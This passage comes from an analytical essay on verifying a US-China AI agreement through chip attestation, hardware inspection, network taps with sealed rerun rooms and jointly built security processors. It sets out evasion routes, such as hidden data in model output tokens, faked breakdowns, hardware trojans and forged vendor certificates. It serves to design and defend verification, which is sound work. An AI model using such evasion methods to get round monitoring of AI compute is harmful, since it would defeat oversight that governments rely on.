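(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 56%.

That would justify an investigation, but it is weak grounds for an accusation.

A real verifier wouldn't know in advance which kind of cheating to expect. Suppose it divides its 20% suspicion into a 15% chance of state-backed cheating and a 5% chance that the operator is cheating alone. A pass is evidence only against the operator cheating alone, so it lowers that chance from 5% to about 0.5% and leaves the chance of state-backed cheating at about 15%.

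Adding a second Chinese vendor helps only to the extent that its reports are independent of the first vendor's. Harack and colleagues show how independent checks can reinforce each other. A cheater with a 20% chance of beating one check and a 5% chance of beating another has only a 1% chance of beating both. Reports from a Hygon processor and a Huawei accelerator might be nearly independent if the operator had corrupted just one of the vendors, but not if the government could instruct both.

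### Uses for a root of trust that the verifier distrusts

A Chinese root of trust can protect Chinese model weights from US inspectors. When an American test program runs beside a Chinese model, China can use the attestation report to check that the program is the version Chinese experts reviewed. China is the party that has to trust this protection, so the United States doesn't need to trust Hygon for it. The approved program could also limit what leaves the machine to a small result, such as pass or fail, as Baker and colleagues suggest. A thousand pass-or-fail answers contain at most 125 bytes of information, while the weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes.

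The United States would still need another reason to believe the test result. But if China felt its weights were safe, it might let inspectors into buildings it would otherwise keep closed, and they could gather other evidence there.

Beijing could also use attestation to police its own companies. MIRI notes that domestic companies tend to be less adversarial than foreign states and less willing to break the law. A Chinese regulator could require large Ascend clusters to log their training runs and could keep the reference hashes itself. Huawei would have little reason to deceive the government on a customer's behalf, though the regulator would need other checks on Huawei's own data centres. The imperfect counters in existing chips may be good enough for this purpose, since Ansari recommends adapting them for domestic rules where cloud companies cooperate.

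This would help the United States too. Baker and colleagues suggest judging whether a government was complicit in a violation by whether it reported it, because a government can reasonably be expected to notice problems on its own territory before a foreign verifier does. Beijing would find it harder to claim ignorance of a large illegal training run if it had a working attestation system for its data centres.

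US inspectors could use the same reports to catch a company that breaks the agreement without state help. A developer might exceed a training limit to get ahead of its rivals, even though Beijing wanted to comply. The reports are most useful for this when the operator and the vendor have separate owners and interests. They would be less useful if Sugon, a major Hygon shareholder, ran a data centre with Hygon chips.

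Attestation also produces signed statements that other evidence may later contradict. Harack and colleagues describe cryptographic commitments, in which a prover sends a hash of private data now and can reveal the data later. A data centre could sign a hash of its training log every day and send it to the verifier. The hash would not disclose the log, but if the operator later changed the log, the verifier would find out when it was revealed. If an engineer defected two years later with a different log for the same day, the operator would have to explain the discrepancy. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a forum post, describes a design based on a similar principle, in which the verifier picks random samples from records that the prover has already committed to and recomputes them on several kinds of trusted hardware.

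For this to work, the verifier has to keep its own dated copies of the signed statements, because a dishonest vendor could sign a replacement and backdate it. The prover might also claim that someone had stolen the key. The agreement could guard against this by holding China responsible for everything signed with a declared key until it reports the key stolen. Even then, as Harack and colleagues warn, a false declaration may go undetected for a long time. Signed statements would help prove a violation afterwards but might not reveal it in time to stop it.

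### Whether the risk of exposure would deter a vendor from lying

So far, we have assumed that a vendor able to lie might do so. An optimist could object that the vendor has reason not to, because getting caught signing one false report would cast doubt on every certificate it had ever issued. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on hardware guarantees for AI chips, assume that retaliation can deter detectable attacks on a verification system.

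Detection is the difficult part. In a simple model, the threat of exposure deters a lie only if

q × L > G,

where q is the chance of exposure, L is the resulting loss and G is the gain from lying. If exposure would cost five times as much as the lie would gain, q has to be above 20%. If q is only 2%, exposure has to cost more than 50 times the gain.

The chance of exposure depends on the method. Secretly changing a chip's circuits is fairly risky, because a manufacturing expert told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally know about a change to an existing design. Testing can catch altered chips too. Aarne and Petrie suggest closely examining about one in every 1,000 finished devices. If a factory made 1,000 altered devices, the chance that at least one of them would be in the sample is

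1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

Issuing a false certificate is much safer for the vendor than altering a chip, because it leaves no altered hardware for anyone to find. Others would probably discover it only through a leak or conflicting evidence from elsewhere.

Such secrets can last for decades. From 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the Swiss company Crypto AG and used it to sell rigged cipher machines to foreign governments, despite the risk to its reputation. Customers had suspicions, but the full story became public only in 2020, after the company had been broken up.

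A government that discovers a lie may be reluctant to expose it, because doing so could reveal its intelligence sources, as Harack and colleagues note. The vendor could also pass off a backdoor as an honest mistake.

The threat also depends on what the vendor has left to lose. Hygon sells mainly in China and is already on the US Entity List, so further American sanctions would do it limited harm. Huawei has more foreign business at stake. But if Beijing ordered either company to lie, the decision would really be Beijing's, and it would weigh the advantage of cheating against the risk of losing the agreement and any limits it places on American AI. If Beijing valued those limits highly, the risk of losing them could deter it more than damage to a vendor's reputation would.

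The risk of exposure deters a vendor more when it is secretly helping a customer without Beijing's approval, because both governments would then want to uncover the lie and China could prosecute the people responsible.

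## Checks that do not depend on trusting the Chinese vendor

If fear of exposure might not keep Huawei or Hygon honest, a verifier needs evidence that the vendor could not forge alone. Researchers have proposed that inspectors could take the vendor's chips apart, demand a second signature from a device with a different owner, watch the data centre's traffic with their own equipment, or help to build a new security chip.

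### Taking the vendor's chip apart

Baker and colleagues set out how a verifier could inspect a chip whose designer it distrusts. The vendor first discloses the design, or at least the part that holds the keys and signs the reports. The inspectors then work through three comparisons:

1. They check the silicon against the disclosed layout. A laboratory strips a chip one layer at a time ("delayering"), photographs each layer with an electron microscope, and compares the pictures with the layout.
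2. They check the layout against the disclosed circuit, working backwards from the layout to a list of components and the wires between them. Chip companies already do this to investigate faults and patent disputes. The inspectors could instead rerun the software that generated the layout, but one modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores, and the software may not give the same result twice.
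3. They check the circuit for backdoors.

A modern chip can have up to 100 layers. To save time, a laboratory could use a separate copy of the chip for each layer and scan the copies in parallel. This suits the search for backdoors in the design, but it works poorly for finding substituted chips because it assumes that all the copies are identical. The laboratory could also scan only the security module, as long as it follows the wires far enough to confirm that the module controls the rest of the chip. The scan should include the read-only memory that holds the first boot code, since no earlier code runs that could measure it.

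The same scans can expose false performance figures, because they show how many operations the chip can perform in each clock cycle.

### What 300 chips can show

Suppose that 1% of the chips in a data centre are substitutes with an altered circuit. A randomly chosen chip is genuine with probability 0.99, so the chance that 300 random samples include at least one substitute is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

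The result is almost the same for a site with 10,000 chips as for one with a million, although the smaller site would lose 3% of its chips to the laboratory. Rarer substitutes need much larger samples:

| Chips examined | Chance of a hit if 1% are substitutes | Chance of a hit if 0.1% are substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

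A hidden training run needs thousands of chips, so a prover that relied on altered chips would have to alter enough of them for sampling to detect. Rigging a safety test, however, might take only one altered server. The verifier should therefore choose the server for each test at random just before sending the questions, and remove its chips for scanning afterwards.

These figures assume that the laboratory recognises every substitute it examines. If it recognises only half of them, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of catching one in 300 samples falls to

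1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.5)^300 ≈ 78%.

A backdoor in the vendor's master design is in every chip, so examining more chips barely improves the odds of finding it. If the analysts have a 10% chance of recognising the backdoor in one chip, they still have roughly a 10% chance after 300, since they are studying the same circuit with the same methods. They would do better to spend the money on sharper images or on a second team that uses different methods.

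In 2023 German researchers compared electron-microscope images of four chips with their designs and found 37 of 40 deliberate changes, according to Innovations Report's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The three they missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest features. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy et al., 2026) reanalysed the images with a better algorithm that missed none of the 40. But it also found pairs of standard cells, the ready-made building blocks of a circuit, that do opposite things and look the same in the images. The 28-nanometre chip had five such pairs. In a design study, swapping two or three cells was enough to make a small processor treat every program as fully privileged.

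Ascend chips have much finer features than any of those four chips. The study also assumed that the inspector has a trustworthy design to compare the pictures with, which a verifier of Chinese chips would not have. More sensitive microscopy can distinguish some of the lookalike cells, but using it across a whole chip would be expensive. It would be better to design the chip without lookalike cells, which Dorschel and colleagues expect would make it only slightly larger or slower. An agreement could require this for the security module.

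*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single technique protects well enough against tampering during design and manufacture. It recommends several layers of checks, carried out by neutral third parties, with the most effort going to the most critical chips.

### New keys and reference hashes

A clean circuit is no evidence about who has copies of its key. Baker and colleagues list key generation among the problems of a distrusted designer without prescribing a procedure. One possible procedure builds each chip's SM2 key from two secrets:

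1. The chip has a secret number a, which the vendor may have copied. It announces the point A = aG.
2. The verifier records A, and only then gives the chip a second secret number, b.
3. The chip adds them to get its private key, d = a + b modulo n.
4. The verifier computes the public key as A + bG and accepts only reports that match it.

On the toy curve used earlier, take a = 3 and b = 4. Then A = (10, 6) and bG = (3, 1), and their sum is (0, 6), the public key for d = 7. A vendor that kept a copy of a doesn't know b, and the verifier doesn't know a, so neither can forge a report alone. The chip must announce A before it sees b. Otherwise, a dishonest chip could choose A so that the sum was a public key for which the vendor already had the private key.

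This procedure protects against copies made at the factory, but a rigged chip could still pass b to the vendor or leak d through its choice of k.

Requiring both sides to sign new firmware, as suggested earlier, would work only if the chips also rejected the vendor's old signing key. Revoking keys is routine in cryptographic systems, as Baker and colleagues point out, but the chip's first boot code has to support it. That code is often permanent, and if it is, nobody can add support for revocation later.

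For closed firmware, the verifier could get its reference hashes from the jointly simulated start-up mentioned earlier. If the simulation ran on a protected machine that released only the hashes, the verifier would not need to see the code. However, both sides would have to trust that machine, and only a source-code inspection like the one in Banbury could show whether the firmware was harmless.

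### Two signatures from different owners

Instead of opening the processor, a verifier could ask a second device to confirm what the processor reports. In October 2025 the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which supports open-source cloud software, described a way to combine a processor's attestation with a TPM's. The aim was to make companies less dependent on the processor's vendor. It works as follows:

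1. When a server enters service, its physical TPM creates an attestation key, and a certificate authority chosen by the company certifies it.
2. When a protected virtual machine starts, a virtual TPM starts with it. This is a program that imitates a TPM and runs in a partition that the processor protects. The hypervisor passes its request for a certificate to the physical TPM, which works with the authority to issue one.
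3. The virtual TPM measures the virtual machine's software and signs a report.
4. The verifier follows the certificates from the authority to the physical TPM, then to the virtual TPM and its report. It can check the processor's own report as well.

According to CNCF, the first version is already in production on Hygon's CSV, and the TPM modules are standard and cheap. A verifier could adapt the method by supplying TPMs made outside China and running the certificate authority itself. Hygon could then no longer make a nonexistent machine appear real just by signing a certificate for it, because the machine would also need a TPM that the verifier had enrolled.

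The second signature adds much less to the evidence about software. Suppose Hygon's processor has a backdoor that lets an operator replace the approved test program. The virtual TPM runs on that processor and hashes whatever data the processor gives it, so the backdoor could make it record the approved hash. The physical TPM does not measure the program. It has only helped to certify a key, and that certificate remains valid. The verifier then has two signatures based on a single measurement of the program.

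A second device helps only if it makes its own observations instead of relying on the processor's reports. For example, a module from another maker, wired to the memory chip that stores the server's firmware, could read and hash the firmware without going through the processor. But this would check only the stored copy, and the processor might run different code from its internal memory. A power meter on the supply cable is more independent because the processor can change the reading only by changing how much electricity it uses, but the reading reveals little about the work. Network traffic reveals more, and the verifier can record it without relying on the processor.

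### Checking traffic instead of chips

According to the online essay *If you can't trust then verify*, decades of arms-control talks between the United States and Russia never produced a chip design that both trusted, but each side was willing to trust its own chips. Some researchers have therefore stopped looking for a chip both sides can trust. In their approach, each side brings its own processors and checks what the other side's processors send out. Naci Cankaya of MIRI gives the fullest account of it in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*.

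The only parts both sides have to inspect are simple optical parts and the enclosures and cabling that keep traffic from bypassing them. The most basic fibre splitter is two glass fibres fused together so that light in one also enters the other. It copies a signal without any circuitry that could hide a backdoor, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. Other optical parts let light through in only one direction.

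Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe the equipment at the edge of the data centre in detail. Suppose that a customer sends a question to an approved model running on Ascend chips in China. The two designs together give this sequence:

1. The question passes through a gateway on the only permitted route into the cluster. The gateway rewrites the parts of each packet's header that could carry hidden messages, and sends packets on at fixed times. Both sides supply the random numbers for the new headers. If the prover's device commits to 1011 and the verifier's to 0110, they reveal the numbers and XOR them to get 1101, which neither side could have chosen.
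2. The model answers. A network tap, built by the verifier, hashes the contents of the question and the answer as they pass.
3. The tap sends only the hashes to the verifier. A splitter gives the prover a copy, so the prover can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap is sending nothing else.
4. A device belonging to the prover retransmits the hashes to remove any message hidden in their timing or in the light itself. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that the hashes have not changed.
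5. The prover stores the question and answer, along with the model version and settings it used.
6. Months later, the verifier picks this hash at random. The prover loads the stored data into a sealed room in the same data centre. The room holds at least three separate groups of computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party.
7. Each group checks the data against the hash, runs the model again, and checks that it gives the same answer. It then applies the agreed rules, such as whether the model is on the approved list.
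8. The groups compare their verdicts. If they agree, a short result leaves the room and both sides receive it.

A prover that can't produce data matching the hash fails the check. If the second run gives a different answer, the prover's records may be false or the equipment may be faulty, and investigators have to find out which. If the groups disagree, no result is released from the room.

This sequence does not rely on Huawei's signature. Huawei's chips could even do most of the computation in the sealed room. A small computer that the verifier trusts would give an Ascend chip the question but not the recorded answer, then compare the chip's answer with the recorded one. Without the recorded answer to copy, a rigged chip would have to run the model correctly to pass.

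The same sampling arithmetic applies to questions and answers. If 1% of them break the rules, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one violation, and the checks destroy nothing. Rerunning a model is also a more sensitive test than inspecting a circuit under a microscope, because it should expose any answer that the declared model didn't produce.

### What could still get past the taps

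The taps are meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving a cluster, though they don't stop the work itself. The prover's best strategy is therefore to hide the results in ordinary traffic.

A language model's answers offer the most room for this. Small rounding differences between chips mean that a second run may not match exactly, and a checker that tolerates these differences leaves about 0.1 bits of hidden capacity per token. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, Cankaya and colleagues calculate

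200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second.

At that rate, a prover could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which every chip is fully occupied and the prover controls every answer. The main remedy is to make the second run match exactly, which requires the prover to record details such as how many requests the chip processed together. DeepSeek published software for this in April 2026. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a related 2026 paper, instead proposes measuring how well a permitted computation predicts each token and treating whatever it can't predict as possible hidden data.

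The prover could send much less data by faking breakdowns. A cluster of that size might have 96 hardware failures a day, and the prover could send about 13 bits per failure by choosing where to cut off each answer. The total, about 1,250 bits a day, could still be enough to report the outcome of a secret experiment.

The design also works only if data can't leave the building by another route. Guards and sensors would have to rule out hidden radios and signals sent through the power cables. The design can't detect a secret data centre elsewhere, and it doesn't restrict what the prover sends in. Training is harder to monitor than answering questions because the chips exchange huge amounts of data that never reach the outside link. The verifier would have to enclose the whole training cluster or tap its much faster internal connections.

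Memory challenges could supplement the taps. The verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and then demands randomly chosen pieces of it within a short deadline. If the machine answers correctly and on time, it has no room left for a hidden model. Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their storage drives would take hours. But the verifier has to know how much memory the machine has, and a vendor could understate it.

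For the prover, the riskiest part is the sealed room, where the verifier's programmable computers handle secret model weights. Even a few leaked bits could matter. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the private data it used, might eventually make the room unnecessary. With zkLLM, one NVIDIA A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, three chips could produce 300 proofs a day. Larger models take longer, and proving the exact rounding is still an open problem.

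### Building hardware together

The two sides could also build a security chip that both trust. The best-known proposal is for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, in which a "guarantee processor" sits beside the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor can report what the AI chip is doing or stop it from breaking agreed rules. Aarne and Petrie consider three ways to develop a design that rival states could accept.

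The quickest way to produce a secure processor is to adapt an existing design. Commercial security modules are a weak starting point because their makers designed them in a hurry and to resist less powerful attackers. Open-source projects such as OpenTitan, a design for a root of trust, are more promising. But a state might still suspect that someone had planted a subtle flaw early on that later reviewers would struggle to find.

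Engineers from both sides could design a new secure processor together. They would have to justify every choice to each other, so a choice that made sense only as a backdoor would stand out. This would take longer than starting from an existing design, and the legal barriers to joint work described earlier would apply.

Instead of designing a guarantee processor together, the states could each build their own to the same specification, and the device would lock if the two gave different outputs. A backdoor in one processor would be useless unless the other gave the same output. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a second processor might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the hardware cost, and they think the project would still be viable. Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure and the part that compares the outputs. Either government could also disable the other's AI chips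 by making its own processor give a different output.

Even if the design is sound, the chips could be tampered with during manufacturing, so inspectors from both sides would watch production and an independent body would test the chips. Neither the factory nor the buyer could choose which chips went where, so a saboteur could not send a bad batch to a particular data centre. China would probably accept this more readily for a small, simple chip than for Ascend, because the simple chip could be made on an older production line, which would keep inspectors out of China's most advanced factories.

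### Cost, time and intrusion

| Approach | Cost | Time | Intrusion | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking chips apart | Destroyed chips, microscopes and specialist labour | Slow, though laboratories can work in parallel | Vendor discloses its design | Laboratories have the basic methods, but matching a whole chip to its design remains a research problem |
| Combined TPM attestation | Low | Available now | Slight | In production on Hygon CSV, but with little independent evidence about software |
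| Network taps and sealed room | Target of under 10% of the monitored hardware, ideally under 1% | Target of weeks or months to deploy | Guards, sensors and the verifier's computers inside the data centre | Most parts exist, but nobody has tested the full system |
| Jointly built hardware | Perhaps 5% to 10% of the AI hardware | One to three years to add a secure processor and enclosure to existing chips, probably longer for a new design | Shared designs and inspectors in factories | Open-source parts exist, but no device that both states trust |

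The targets for the taps are goals from *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, not measurements. The estimate of one to three years comes from Scher and Thiergart, who list both flexHEGs and mutually trusted data centres among the measures that need work well before an agreement. The taps would probably take longer than their target too, because the gateway still has to survive expert attacks and the two governments would have to agree on guards and procedures.

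### Whether mutually trusted chips are worth pursuing

Cankaya recommends that researchers largely give up on processors that two rival states could both trust. He notes that the nuclear arms-control work got no further than extremely simple chips. Researchers have also shown that a factory can sabotage a circuit by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon. This leaves the layout untouched and is very hard to see even with an electron microscope. An agreement that waited for a solution to these problems might come too late.

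Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, argue for building verification into AI chips. Such chips could provide reliable evidence about how people develop and use AI and block some violations before they happen, while keeping the owner's data private. Taps can block few violations, because the verifier examines most of the evidence afterwards. A mechanism inside the chip could also observe work that produces no outside traffic.

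Cankaya has the better case for large processors and for any agreement needed within the next few years. Large processors are too complex for inspectors to rule out a backdoor with known methods, and a new processor takes years to develop. His argument is weaker for a small chip with one fixed task, such as hashing or comparing two outputs. Inspectors could image all of such a chip, and its designers could avoid lookalike cells from the start.

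The two approaches can also share parts. Harack and colleagues think states could verify compliance with rules for AI data centres within a few years of serious effort, using narrow-purpose verification hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* describes taps that are simple enough to inspect physically, because they only collect evidence and leave the complicated checks to other machines. A jointly inspected tap would therefore be a modest step towards shared hardware, and if the inspection missed something, the prover might still notice the problem from its copy of the output.

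A first demonstration would need only one AI server, one gateway and one server to do the checking. Cankaya and colleagues expect the gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with comparatively little spent on parts. American and Chinese engineers could each build their own half from the published specification, then spend months trying to smuggle data past the other side.
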